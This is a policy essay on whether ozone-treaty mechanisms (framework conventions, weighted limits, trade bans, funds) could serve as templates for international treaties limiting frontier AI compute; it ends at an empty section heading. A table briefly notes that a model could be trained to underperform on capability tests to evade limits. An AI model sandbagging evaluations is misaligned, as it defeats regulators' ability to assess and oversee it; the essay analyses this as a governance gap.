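# Ozone treaty mechanisms as templates for international AI agreements

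## What did the ozone treaties do, and who has proposed copying them for AI?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limited, and has by now almost ended, the production of a group of industrial chemicals. Every member state of the United Nations belongs to it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts the reduction at 99 per cent of all ozone-depleting substances (*International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*). Since 2023 a few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the Protocol as a precedent for an international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems, though they differ a good deal in how much of it they would copy. Most designs for an AI treaty are based on other agreements, mainly arms control and the climate convention, even where they resemble the ozone treaty.

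### Two treaties and nine devices

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. They are very stable, which made them safe to handle but lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it settles into a harmless compound. The ozone layer blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and eye damage. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone this way. A few countries, including Norway, then restricted CFCs on their own.

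Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their evidence of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions and leaves detailed limits to later treaties called protocols. It required states to cooperate on "agreed measures, procedures and standards" (quoted in the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*), but not to cut anything. Governments agreed to cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which they signed in September 1987 and which took effect in January 1989. Its original text covered five CFCs and three halons (gases for fighting fires). Developed countries had to hold their production and consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level, then reduce them to 80% of that level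 from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Member states later brought the dates forward, turned the cuts into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals.

The states that have joined the Protocol, called parties, meet every year to make decisions. The table lists the legal devices they use.

| Device | Where it stands | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Convention followed by protocol | Vienna Convention, Articles 2 and 8 | Fixes general duties first and leaves numbers to later treaties |
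| Weighted quantity limits | Montreal Protocol, Articles 2 and 3 | Caps each party's total, counting every chemical by the ozone it destroys per kilogram relative to CFC-11 |
| Adjustable schedules | Article 2, paragraph 9 | Lets the parties change existing limits without new ratification |
| Expert panels | Article 6 | Gives the parties regular reviews of the science, the substitutes and the costs |
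| Exemptions | Articles 2A onwards | Allows stated quantities for uses that the parties accept as essential |
| Trade bans on non-parties | Article 4 | Stops parties from trading the chemicals with states outside the treaty |
| Grace periods | Article 5 | Gives developing countries later deadlines |
| Multilateral Fund | Article 10 | Pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying |
| Compliance committee | Article 8 | Handles parties that miss their targets |

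The fund, the essential-use exemptions and the compliance committee all date from 1990 or later, so an AI agreement copied from the 1987 version of the treaty would lack them. Some observers think these later additions contributed much of the treaty's success. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post, credits the phase-out schedules, the trade measures and the fund together. It argues that the fund, which gets the least attention, contributed the most because it moved money and technology to industrialising countries when China and India were sceptical.

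### What an AI agreement would limit

An AI treaty needs something to control in place of chemicals, and nearly every proposal picks compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model does well on its data. Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They count both as near the 2025 frontier, the highest level of AI capability at the time. Runs on that scale need thousands of specialised chips working together. Analysts count different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after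 a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the usual case for controlling compute. Every kind of AI model needs chips, and inspectors can find and count them, unlike algorithms. They quote the compute researcher Lennart Heim, who estimated that fewer than a hundred actors in the world, perhaps thirty, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. However, compute is only an indicator of danger. A kilogram of CFC-11 damages the ozone layer whatever its owner intends or knows, whereas a better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the compute limit over time.

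### Who names the ozone treaty

Few AI proposals name the ozone treaties. MAGIC, the earliest of the main ones, draws on them only lightly. It would give a single international laboratory a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one common definition describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Member states would forbid everyone else to train systems above a compute limit (Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP) and would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. They would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules. Members would share the scientific and economic gains, and narrow systems such as medical imaging tools would continue as before.

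Hausenloy and colleagues mention Montreal only in two sentences of their conclusion, alongside the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the trade rules that help poorer countries obtain medicines. Their export controls look much like Article 4 of the Protocol, and their sharing of benefits somewhat resembles the Multilateral Fund, but they don't make either comparison. They cite the ozone case as an example of the world moving from CFCs to "safer HFC technology". This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but trap heat. The parties later had to limit them too, through the Kigali Amendment, which EIA campaigned for and which came into force in January 2019. A larger difference is that chemical companies could put a substitute on the market, while Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for safer ways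 of building AI. Finding them would be MAGIC's main job.

Finke (2026) draws more closely on the ozone treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper about how an AI agreement should end. Finke imagines that the NATO states and China have capped the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and asks what would have to happen before they could raise the cap. Part of the answer comes from the Vienna Convention, whose negotiators did not know enough in 1985 to write good limits, so they committed themselves to research and left the limits for later. Finke would handle the conditions for relaxing the cap the same way. A new organisation would have five years to propose them, and if the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

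Finke changes the order of steps, though. Finke's reason is that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so states could start with a convention that had no binding cuts. AI development is fast and exponential, and Finke thinks its risks are much larger, so the limits would have to apply from the first day, with only the exit terms left open. This adaptation is useful because it replaces the part of the ozone model that depended on the circumstances of ozone loss.

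Scher and colleagues, whose compute figures appear above, are harder to classify. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than sixteen H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and some research on AI algorithms would become illegal. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. It also describes an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, that would decide by unanimous consensus. States outside the coalition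 would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects.

This AI treaty resembles the ozone treaties in several ways. It has a common unit for measuring different goods, thresholds that members can revise, and trade pressure on non-members. In a talk about the AI treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the Montreal Protocol an "interesting precedent", but only after discussing the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. The similarities are therefore weak evidence that the AI treaty was modeled on the ozone treaties.

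Few other sources explicitly link the ozone treaties to AI. The clearest proposal is in a forum post by alexbaxter1, for a treaty "modelled on the Montreal Protocol" that would put a verifiable ceiling on training runs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, mentions the Protocol as a possible model in a short optional note. Some mentions are unrelated to treaty design. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, uses CFCs as an example of harm to people who had no part in making or using the product, and compares them with the carbon emissions of data centres.

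### Who only resembles it

Other proposals share features with the ozone treaties but credit different models. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty using principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier AI treaty proposal. Under their draft, member states would meet at least once a year to revise the compute limit, much as the ozone parties revise their schedules, but they do not list the ozone treaties among their sources.

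Some AI proposals call for a framework convention. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, set three aims: to realise and share the benefits of AI, to reduce its severe global risks, and to make legitimate and effective decisions about its future. They list nine possible protocols. The paper also suggests a joint international laboratory, which alone could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above a higher level, "unacceptable" risk, nobody could develop models until adequate controls existed. States used the same two steps, a convention followed by protocols, in Vienna and Montreal, but many other conventions also take this form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review that summarises the CIGI paper, illustrates the form with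 the climate convention.

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under audit. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would set and revise the threshold and examine the models during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and, unlike MAGIC, would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues use the International Atomic Energy Agency and the climate convention as institutional precedents. A newer paper, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), similarly draws on nuclear safety, climate, trade and public health.

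### What a precedent is good for

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter that favours a framework convention on AI, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas argue that most proposals for new AI institutions skip the detailed questions of treaty design and rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies". They warn of inappropriate institutional mimicry, in which states set up a body because it worked in another field, without asking whether the conditions that made it work are present. Their criticism covers the whole literature and does not single out ozone. It applies rather well to MAGIC's two sentences about CFCs, but mostly not to Finke's treatment of the Vienna Convention.

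*The AI Risk Spectrum* says cooperation on ozone worked partly because there was clear scientific agreement on the danger, alternative technologies were in sight, and economic arrangements answered worries about who would pay. AI meets these conditions only partly at best. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and MAGIC lacks an alternative technology. The survey also notes that AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

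Even so, the comparison has defenders with reasonable arguments. Scher makes the most modest one, that historical treaties show states have already done things somewhat like what an AI treaty would require. Scher cautioned the audience against concluding more than that, in particular that such a treaty would be normal or that anyone knows exactly how to run it. Finke adds that governments may have more confidence in a clause that has worked before, so a precedent can help persuade them to sign even where it proves little about the result. alexbaxter1 argues that high-end chips are expensive, hard to make and come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives a treaty something physical to control that the models themselves do not.

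I would put most weight on Scher's argument, because it claims least.

### The diplomatic position in autumn 2026

At the start of October 2026, no treaty limited the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, makes exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and work before deployment, as Villalobos and Maas point out. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal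 controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which the Associated Press (September 2026) described as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November.

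## Should AI agreements begin with a general convention and add binding protocols later?

If governments decide to limit frontier AI by treaty, they will have to choose how much to settle at the start. The 1985 ozone convention settled very little, but governments agreed on a protocol with numerical limits two and a half years later. The climate and tobacco conventions took much longer to produce their first protocols. The ozone talks moved fast largely because of how governments ran them, so an AI treaty that copied only the sequence of convention and protocol would probably take longer.

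### What the Vienna Convention contained

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the five-day conference that adopted the convention in March 1985. Thirty-six states took part. China was one of seven that only observed, according to the conference record in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). Federations of chemical and aerosol manufacturers also sent observers.

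Article 2 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from activities that alter the ozone layer. States must limit an activity only "should it be found" harmful or likely to do harm, and only within their means and capabilities. No article names a body to make that finding.

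The duties on research were much more detailed. Parties undertook to study the chemistry of the stratosphere, the effects of ultraviolet light on people and crops, possible substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and the related economics. An annex lists topics as specific as skin cancer, plankton and satellite instruments. Article 4 covers the exchange of information, including commercial information. Any organization that received confidential data had to combine it with other data before passing it on, so that no one could trace a figure to its source. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, because developers closely guard their training methods and chip purchases.

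The convention also created a secretariat and a Conference of the Parties. The Conference would review the science, set up committees and adopt protocols, but the secretariat had to circulate the text of a protocol six months before its adoption. Only states that belonged to the convention could join a protocol, and only a protocol's members could make decisions about it. This last rule matters for AI because it lets willing states go ahead without giving unwilling ones a vote on the details.

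The Vienna Convention had no limits, timetable, trade measures or fund. Parties had to report the measures they had taken, but there was no procedure for dealing with a state that had taken none. If the two sides in a dispute had not both accepted arbitration or the International Court of Justice, a commission would make a recommendation that they had to consider in good faith. Any party could leave after four years, on one year's notice.

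### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments had meant to do more in Vienna, but the experts who drafted the convention had not finished an accompanying protocol on CFCs. The conference therefore passed a resolution, recorded by UNEP, asking UNEP's executive director to convene a working group to continue the work. The resolution also requested a workshop on production forecasts and the cost of controls, authorised a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987", and urged states to curb their CFC emissions as far as they could in the meantime. Evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole emerged two months later and raised the pressure on the negotiators.

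The Montreal Protocol did not depend on the Vienna Convention being in force. The convention could bind states only after twenty had ratified it, that is, given formal consent. It took effect on 22 September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol. The Conference of the Parties had not yet met when they signed, so it could not have adopted the protocol. The protocol came out of a working group that had a draft, an organiser and a target year.

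Villalobos and Maas treat ozone as an exception among framework conventions and say the protocol entered into force four months after the convention. The gap was actually a little over three months, but this short gap makes the process look faster than it was, because the convention had spent three and a half years collecting ratifications. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states or regional bodies, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it and the convention was in force. It took effect on 1 January 1989. The freeze on CFCs began that July, and the first cut came in 1993, eight years after the Vienna Convention was adopted.

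### The case for starting with general terms

A general treaty is easier to sign because it requires little of a government. Villalobos and Maas think this could matter a good deal for AI, where they consider two rival treaties plausible. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China might gather countries of the Global South around benefit-sharing and strict rules on risk. A single convention could commit both groups to vague versions of the same duties and leave their disagreements to later protocols.

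Once a convention is in force, later agreements are also easier to negotiate, because states have already settled who takes part, how they vote and who runs the meetings. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's argument that a standing assembly limits a state's freedom to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue, and so assures other states of a place in the negotiations. This would appeal most to countries that fear the leading AI states will make the decisions among themselves. The ozone case supports the argument only for what came after the Montreal Protocol, because the convention's assembly played no part in producing that first protocol.

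The remaining argument for starting with a general convention is that states can put off rules on matters they do not yet understand. Early in the life of a technology, nobody knows which rules it needs, and by the time they know, the technology is hard to change. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might get the rules wrong and then keep them for decades, because large treaties are hard to amend. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, add that states can agree on urgent protocols first and take longer over contentious ones.

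### The case against

The most obvious objection is that states may sign the convention and never agree to binding protocols. Villalobos and Maas discuss this risk, though on balance they favour a convention. General duties set a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but others will treat it as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly attributes slow cuts in emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. They also cite the term "empty institutions" for bodies that meet and report without changing what states do.

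The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück argues that if states need a framework convention, they have probably failed to agree on limits, and the protocols will run into the same disagreement. Her point also complicates comparisons between treaties. Slow protocols may result from the disagreement that led governments to choose a framework, in which case a single detailed treaty would have been just as slow or would have failed.

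The main drawback of starting with a general convention on AI may be the delay. Villalobos and Maas think the global risks from AI could be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair, and they doubt that governments can safely begin with unspecific duties. Finke has the same worry and proposes setting the limits first and leaving the exit terms open.

### How long protocols have taken

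The table gives the dates for the ozone convention and four others. "Agreed" means that governments had settled the text, and the last column gives the time from that date to the day the first protocol took effect.

| Subject | Convention agreed | First protocol agreed | Protocol in force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
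| Biodiversity | June 1992 | January 2000 | September 2003 | 11 years 3 months |
| Organised crime | November 2000 | November 2000 | December 2003 | 3 years 1 month |
| Tobacco | May 2003 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15 years 4 months |

These intervals reflect different kinds of delay. The climate interval includes more than seven years of waiting for ratifications after governments had agreed the text of the Kyoto Protocol. Tobacco looks the worst, but its protocol deals with smuggling, and the parent convention already contained firm duties, such as health warnings on packets within three years.

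The organised-crime convention is the most instructive example in the table for AI. The UN General Assembly adopted it in a single resolution with two protocols, on human trafficking and the smuggling of migrants. Ratification still took three years, but no later negotiation had to start from scratch. Ozone negotiators had also tried to adopt a protocol alongside their convention in 1985, but could not agree on one. The two-step approach therefore does not require a long gap between the convention and its protocols.

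If governments agreed on an AI convention this month, its first protocol would take effect in mid-2030 on the ozone timetable, or in 2039 on the climate timetable.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew about sixtyfold in those 29 months, which is almost exactly the wait between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

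METR changed its method in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but even the full reduction would leave GPT-5's horizon about fifty times as long as GPT-4's. The tasks are mostly in software, and models fail about half of their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models of spring 2026 had already reached that level, so nobody can read the trend much beyond them. A longer horizon does not necessarily mean more danger. Still, the ozone negotiators were dealing with the same CFCs at Montreal in 1987 as at Vienna in 1985, while a negotiator who began with GPT-4 in mind would have faced a very different kind of system after the same interval.

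This also weakens the argument for delaying binding protocols because of uncertainty. Governments do learn more about a technology by waiting, but it may change faster than their understanding improves.

### Two designs for an AI convention

The CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues and the chapter by Villalobos and Maas both propose designs meant to keep the breadth of a convention without the long wait for binding protocols. Neither design is based on the ozone treaties. Villalobos and Maas mention the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol among many other cases, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the climate and organised-crime conventions as their examples.

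Cass-Beggs and colleagues group their nine possible protocols under three aims. Three protocols on benefits would widen access to safe AI tools, use AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and share the economic gains. Four would address risks: threats to public safety, concentrated power, AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs, and military use. The last two would set up fair ways to make decisions about future AI, and a worldwide discussion of AGI and of AI systems that might be sentient.

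They would negotiate the protocol on public safety early. They think weaponised or uncontrolled AI could kill millions or even billions of people, possibly within a few years, and they expect governments to agree more easily on avoiding a catastrophe than on the other subjects. Talks on those subjects could run in parallel. To save time, the convention might create little more than a conference of the parties and let the protocols set up other bodies. The safety protocol could begin with a core group of states, though it would eventually have to cover all states.

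This protocol would set no common rules for models with negligible global risk. Developers and users of models with "manageable" risk would need a licence under shared standards, which might require outside evaluations and security against model theft. The protocol would confine riskier models to a joint laboratory or ban them.

Much of the difficulty is in agreeing on the safety protocol. States that could agree on licensing and a joint laboratory would hardly need a convention to help them. The convention would mostly serve the other states, giving them a seat in the conference and a promise of later talks on benefits. That is useful because Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the safety rules to apply to those states eventually. But if the safety protocol stalled, the convention would be left with its principles and its conference, as the climate convention was before Kyoto.

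The hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas favour deals with this problem more directly. It would put detailed duties in the parent treaty where states already agree and leave other questions for later. They point to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for shipments and left liability to a protocol. An existing or new body would check compliance from the start. If states refused that, the treaty would include a basic compliance system that the conference of the parties could expand, possibly without a protocol. The treaty would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and tie economic advantages to compliance.

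The list with deadlines seems the most useful of these ideas because it would give every AI protocol a target year, much like the one the Vienna resolution set for the CFC protocol. That resolution worked even though it had no legal force, but its negotiators already had a draft and wanted to finish it.

The hybrid's weak point is that states agree on so little. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions of 2024 in which governments endorsed AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and respects human rights. They build on these resolutions, and on what they see as a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be off limits, to suggest possible bans on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might be misaligned (pursue goals their developers did not intend) or would be easy to misuse. A state can accept the resolutions and reject every one of these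 bans. Support for a ban on long-range planning has also become harder to win since they wrote, because companies now market models for the long tasks that METR measures. A hybrid treaty signed today could probably include duties to report incidents and share test results, but a limit on training would still have to wait for a protocol.

### What exists, and what states have proposed

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has already produced a framework convention on AI. It negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law between 2022 and 2024. The European Union and eleven states from outside the Council, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part, but China did not. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day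 it opened for signature. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council, so it can take effect without ratification by any state that builds frontier models.

The convention has several weaknesses as a base for a global treaty. Villalobos and Maas judge that most of its duties repeat existing international rules and that it pays less attention to the risks of advanced models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that each country can decide how the convention applies to private companies. A state that is not already in the group can join only if every party consents, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the convention as open to all countries.

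States may stay out of a treaty they did not help write, even if it is open to them. Villalobos and Maas give the example of the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Brazil declined to sign until 2022 and India has never signed, partly because neither took part in the negotiations.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, two governments raised the idea of a wider agreement. Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye told the Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue, and called for faster work on an international AI convention. Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". His wording is more cautious than the headline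 of The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, and the comparison with the climate convention comes from that article.

Balakrishnan said it was too late to call a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports his suggestion that states that disagree about how to govern AI could still build a shared understanding of its capabilities and risks, make their testing methods comparable and report serious incidents quickly across borders. He would build on existing UN efforts such as its scientific panel on AI, and perhaps add an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted tests before deployment and limits on what autonomous systems may do. His proposals on research and information are close to what the Vienna Convention contained,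 and states could agree on them soonest. A convention limited to those proposals would leave AI roughly where ozone stood in 1985, with a treaty but no binding limits.

Finland and Norway went further on 21 September, launching a call for control of frontier models that favours binding international oversight by governments over self-regulation by companies. More than twenty countries and the European Union signed it, according to The Business Times' *新加坡提议设立联合国人工智能安全框架公约*, a Chinese version of the Straits Times report. Singapore and Türkiye were among the supporters. Akıllı's newspaper column *Kürsüden Sözleşmeye* (2026) adds that the call raises the option of an international verification body, and that neither the United States nor China joined. President Trump rejected any global control of AI in his speech to the Assembly on 22 September.

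The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had joined. If an AI protocol had the same rule, with compute in place of CFCs, it could not take effect without the United States and probably China.

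## What could an AI treaty count and limit?

If an AI protocol took effect once its members held two-thirds of the world's compute, governments would need a way to add up compute. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem with chemicals of different strengths, and solved it with a formula that weighted each chemical by its strength. The formula would work for AI chips too, but the weights would be far less reliable, because a chip's value depends on what its owner does with it.

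### How the Montreal Protocol adds up chemicals

A tonne of one CFC can do more damage than a tonne of another, so the Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), the amount of ozone a kilogram destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) list the five original CFCs as one group, with ODPs from 0.6 to 1.0, and the three halons as another, with ODPs from 3.0 to 10.0.

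Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each party multiplies the quantity of every chemical it produced each year by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and adds up the results within each group. It does the same for imports and exports. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year, imports 10 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 20 tonnes of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have an ODP of 1.0, and CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8.

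- Production: (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 ODP-tonnes
- Imports: 10 × 1.0 = 10 ODP-tonnes
- Exports: 20 × 1.0 = 20 ODP-tonnes
- Consumption: 140 + 10 − 20 = 130 ODP-tonnes

Since 1993, parties have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-parties. If the 20 tonnes had gone to a state outside the treaty, the country's consumption would have been 150.

The formula lets each government choose which chemicals within a group to cut. A country with a baseline of 130 ODP-tonnes that had to come down to 80% of it would need to remove 26 ODP-tonnes. It could give up 26 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 combined, 32.5 tonnes of CFC-113, or some mixture. A country whose electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, as Japan's did, could keep the solvent and take the whole cut from spray cans and refrigeration. It could not offset extra CFCs by cutting halons, because each group has its own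 limit.

A footnote to the list describes the weights as estimates that the parties would review and revise periodically. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, for example, lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

The uncertainty did little harm, both because the parties could revise the weights and because of the chemicals themselves. The strongest CFC on the original list had less than twice the weight of the weakest, so even a poor estimate could not distort a country's total very far. The parties also later phased out the chemicals, and a country that produces none scores zero under any weight. An AI treaty would probably allow millions of chips to stay in use, so a wrong weight would keep distorting the totals for as long as the treaty lasted.

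A weight also measures only one kind of harm. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count equally for ozone, but the annexes give CFC-12 more than twice the global warming potential of CFC-11 (10,900 versus 4,750). When the parties decided to limit HFCs for their effect on the climate, they weighted them by warming potential instead.

### Four things an AI treaty could count

| Quantity | Who can measure it | How someone could evade a limit | How closely it tracks danger |
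|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP used in training | The developer, from its own records; outsiders mostly estimate | Start from an existing model, or train on another model's outputs | Loosely, and less so as training methods improve |
| Installed chips, in H100-equivalents | Owners, cloud companies and inspectors | Hide or scatter chips, or buy types that the weights undervalue | Indicates what an owner could do with them |
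| Chips produced | A few manufacturers, and customs offices | Smuggle chips or build undeclared factories | Very loosely, since most uses are ordinary |
| Tested capabilities | The developer, and testers with access to the model | Train the model to do badly on the test, or test it carelessly | Most closely, for the dangers that testers look for |

The number of chips produced is the nearest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs, and a government could apply the ozone treaty's consumption formula to chips without changing it. Most AI proposals, however, start from the size of training runs, which has no counterpart in the treaty.

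### Limits on training runs

A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time. Outsiders have much less information. For *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, looked for signs of the training hardware behind the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026.

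The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, use these numbers:

| Text | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 10²² FLOP in training | Approval beforehand, and monitoring |
| Draft agreement | 10²³ FLOP in post-training | Ban |
| Draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP in training | Ban |
| Draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | Owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |
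| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk |

A developer may cross the EU threshold, but it must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results or number of users.

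The EU's threshold is ten times the draft agreement's limit, and developers have far exceeded both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is fifty times the EU threshold and five hundred times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of their text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes commentary describing the numbers as best guesses that need further study.

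The draft's limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an owner who stayed just within the chip limit could hardly train a forbidden model from scratch. But the same chips would reach the 10²² reporting threshold in a week and the 10²³ limit on post-training in about 73 days. Real chips run well below their rated speed, perhaps at half of it, which would double these times. Even so, further training of an existing model is the easiest thing to do outside the monitored facilities.

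Treaty drafters also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and they calculate faster but less accurately with fewer bits. The annotated draft counts either the raw number of operations in a run or its equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations is equivalent to half as many 16-bit operations but would still count as 10²⁴, so developers could not lower the count by switching from 16 bits to 8.

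Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text produced by a larger "teacher" model, is harder to deal with. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word), while producing text takes about two. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of the draft's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s could finish it in under four days at full speed.

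If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, producing the text takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, eight times as much as training the student. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating text does not change any parameters, so it falls outside the definition. The EU's law handles the case better because its recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data in the training total. Under that rule the student's total would be about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, above the draft's reporting threshold.

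Even the EU rule leaves out the FLOP used to train the teacher, which is usually by far the largest amount. The rule also depends on someone knowing where the text came from, and a developer could buy it through a commercial service in another country. A student of this size would be weaker than its teacher overall, though it might come close on a narrow task.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

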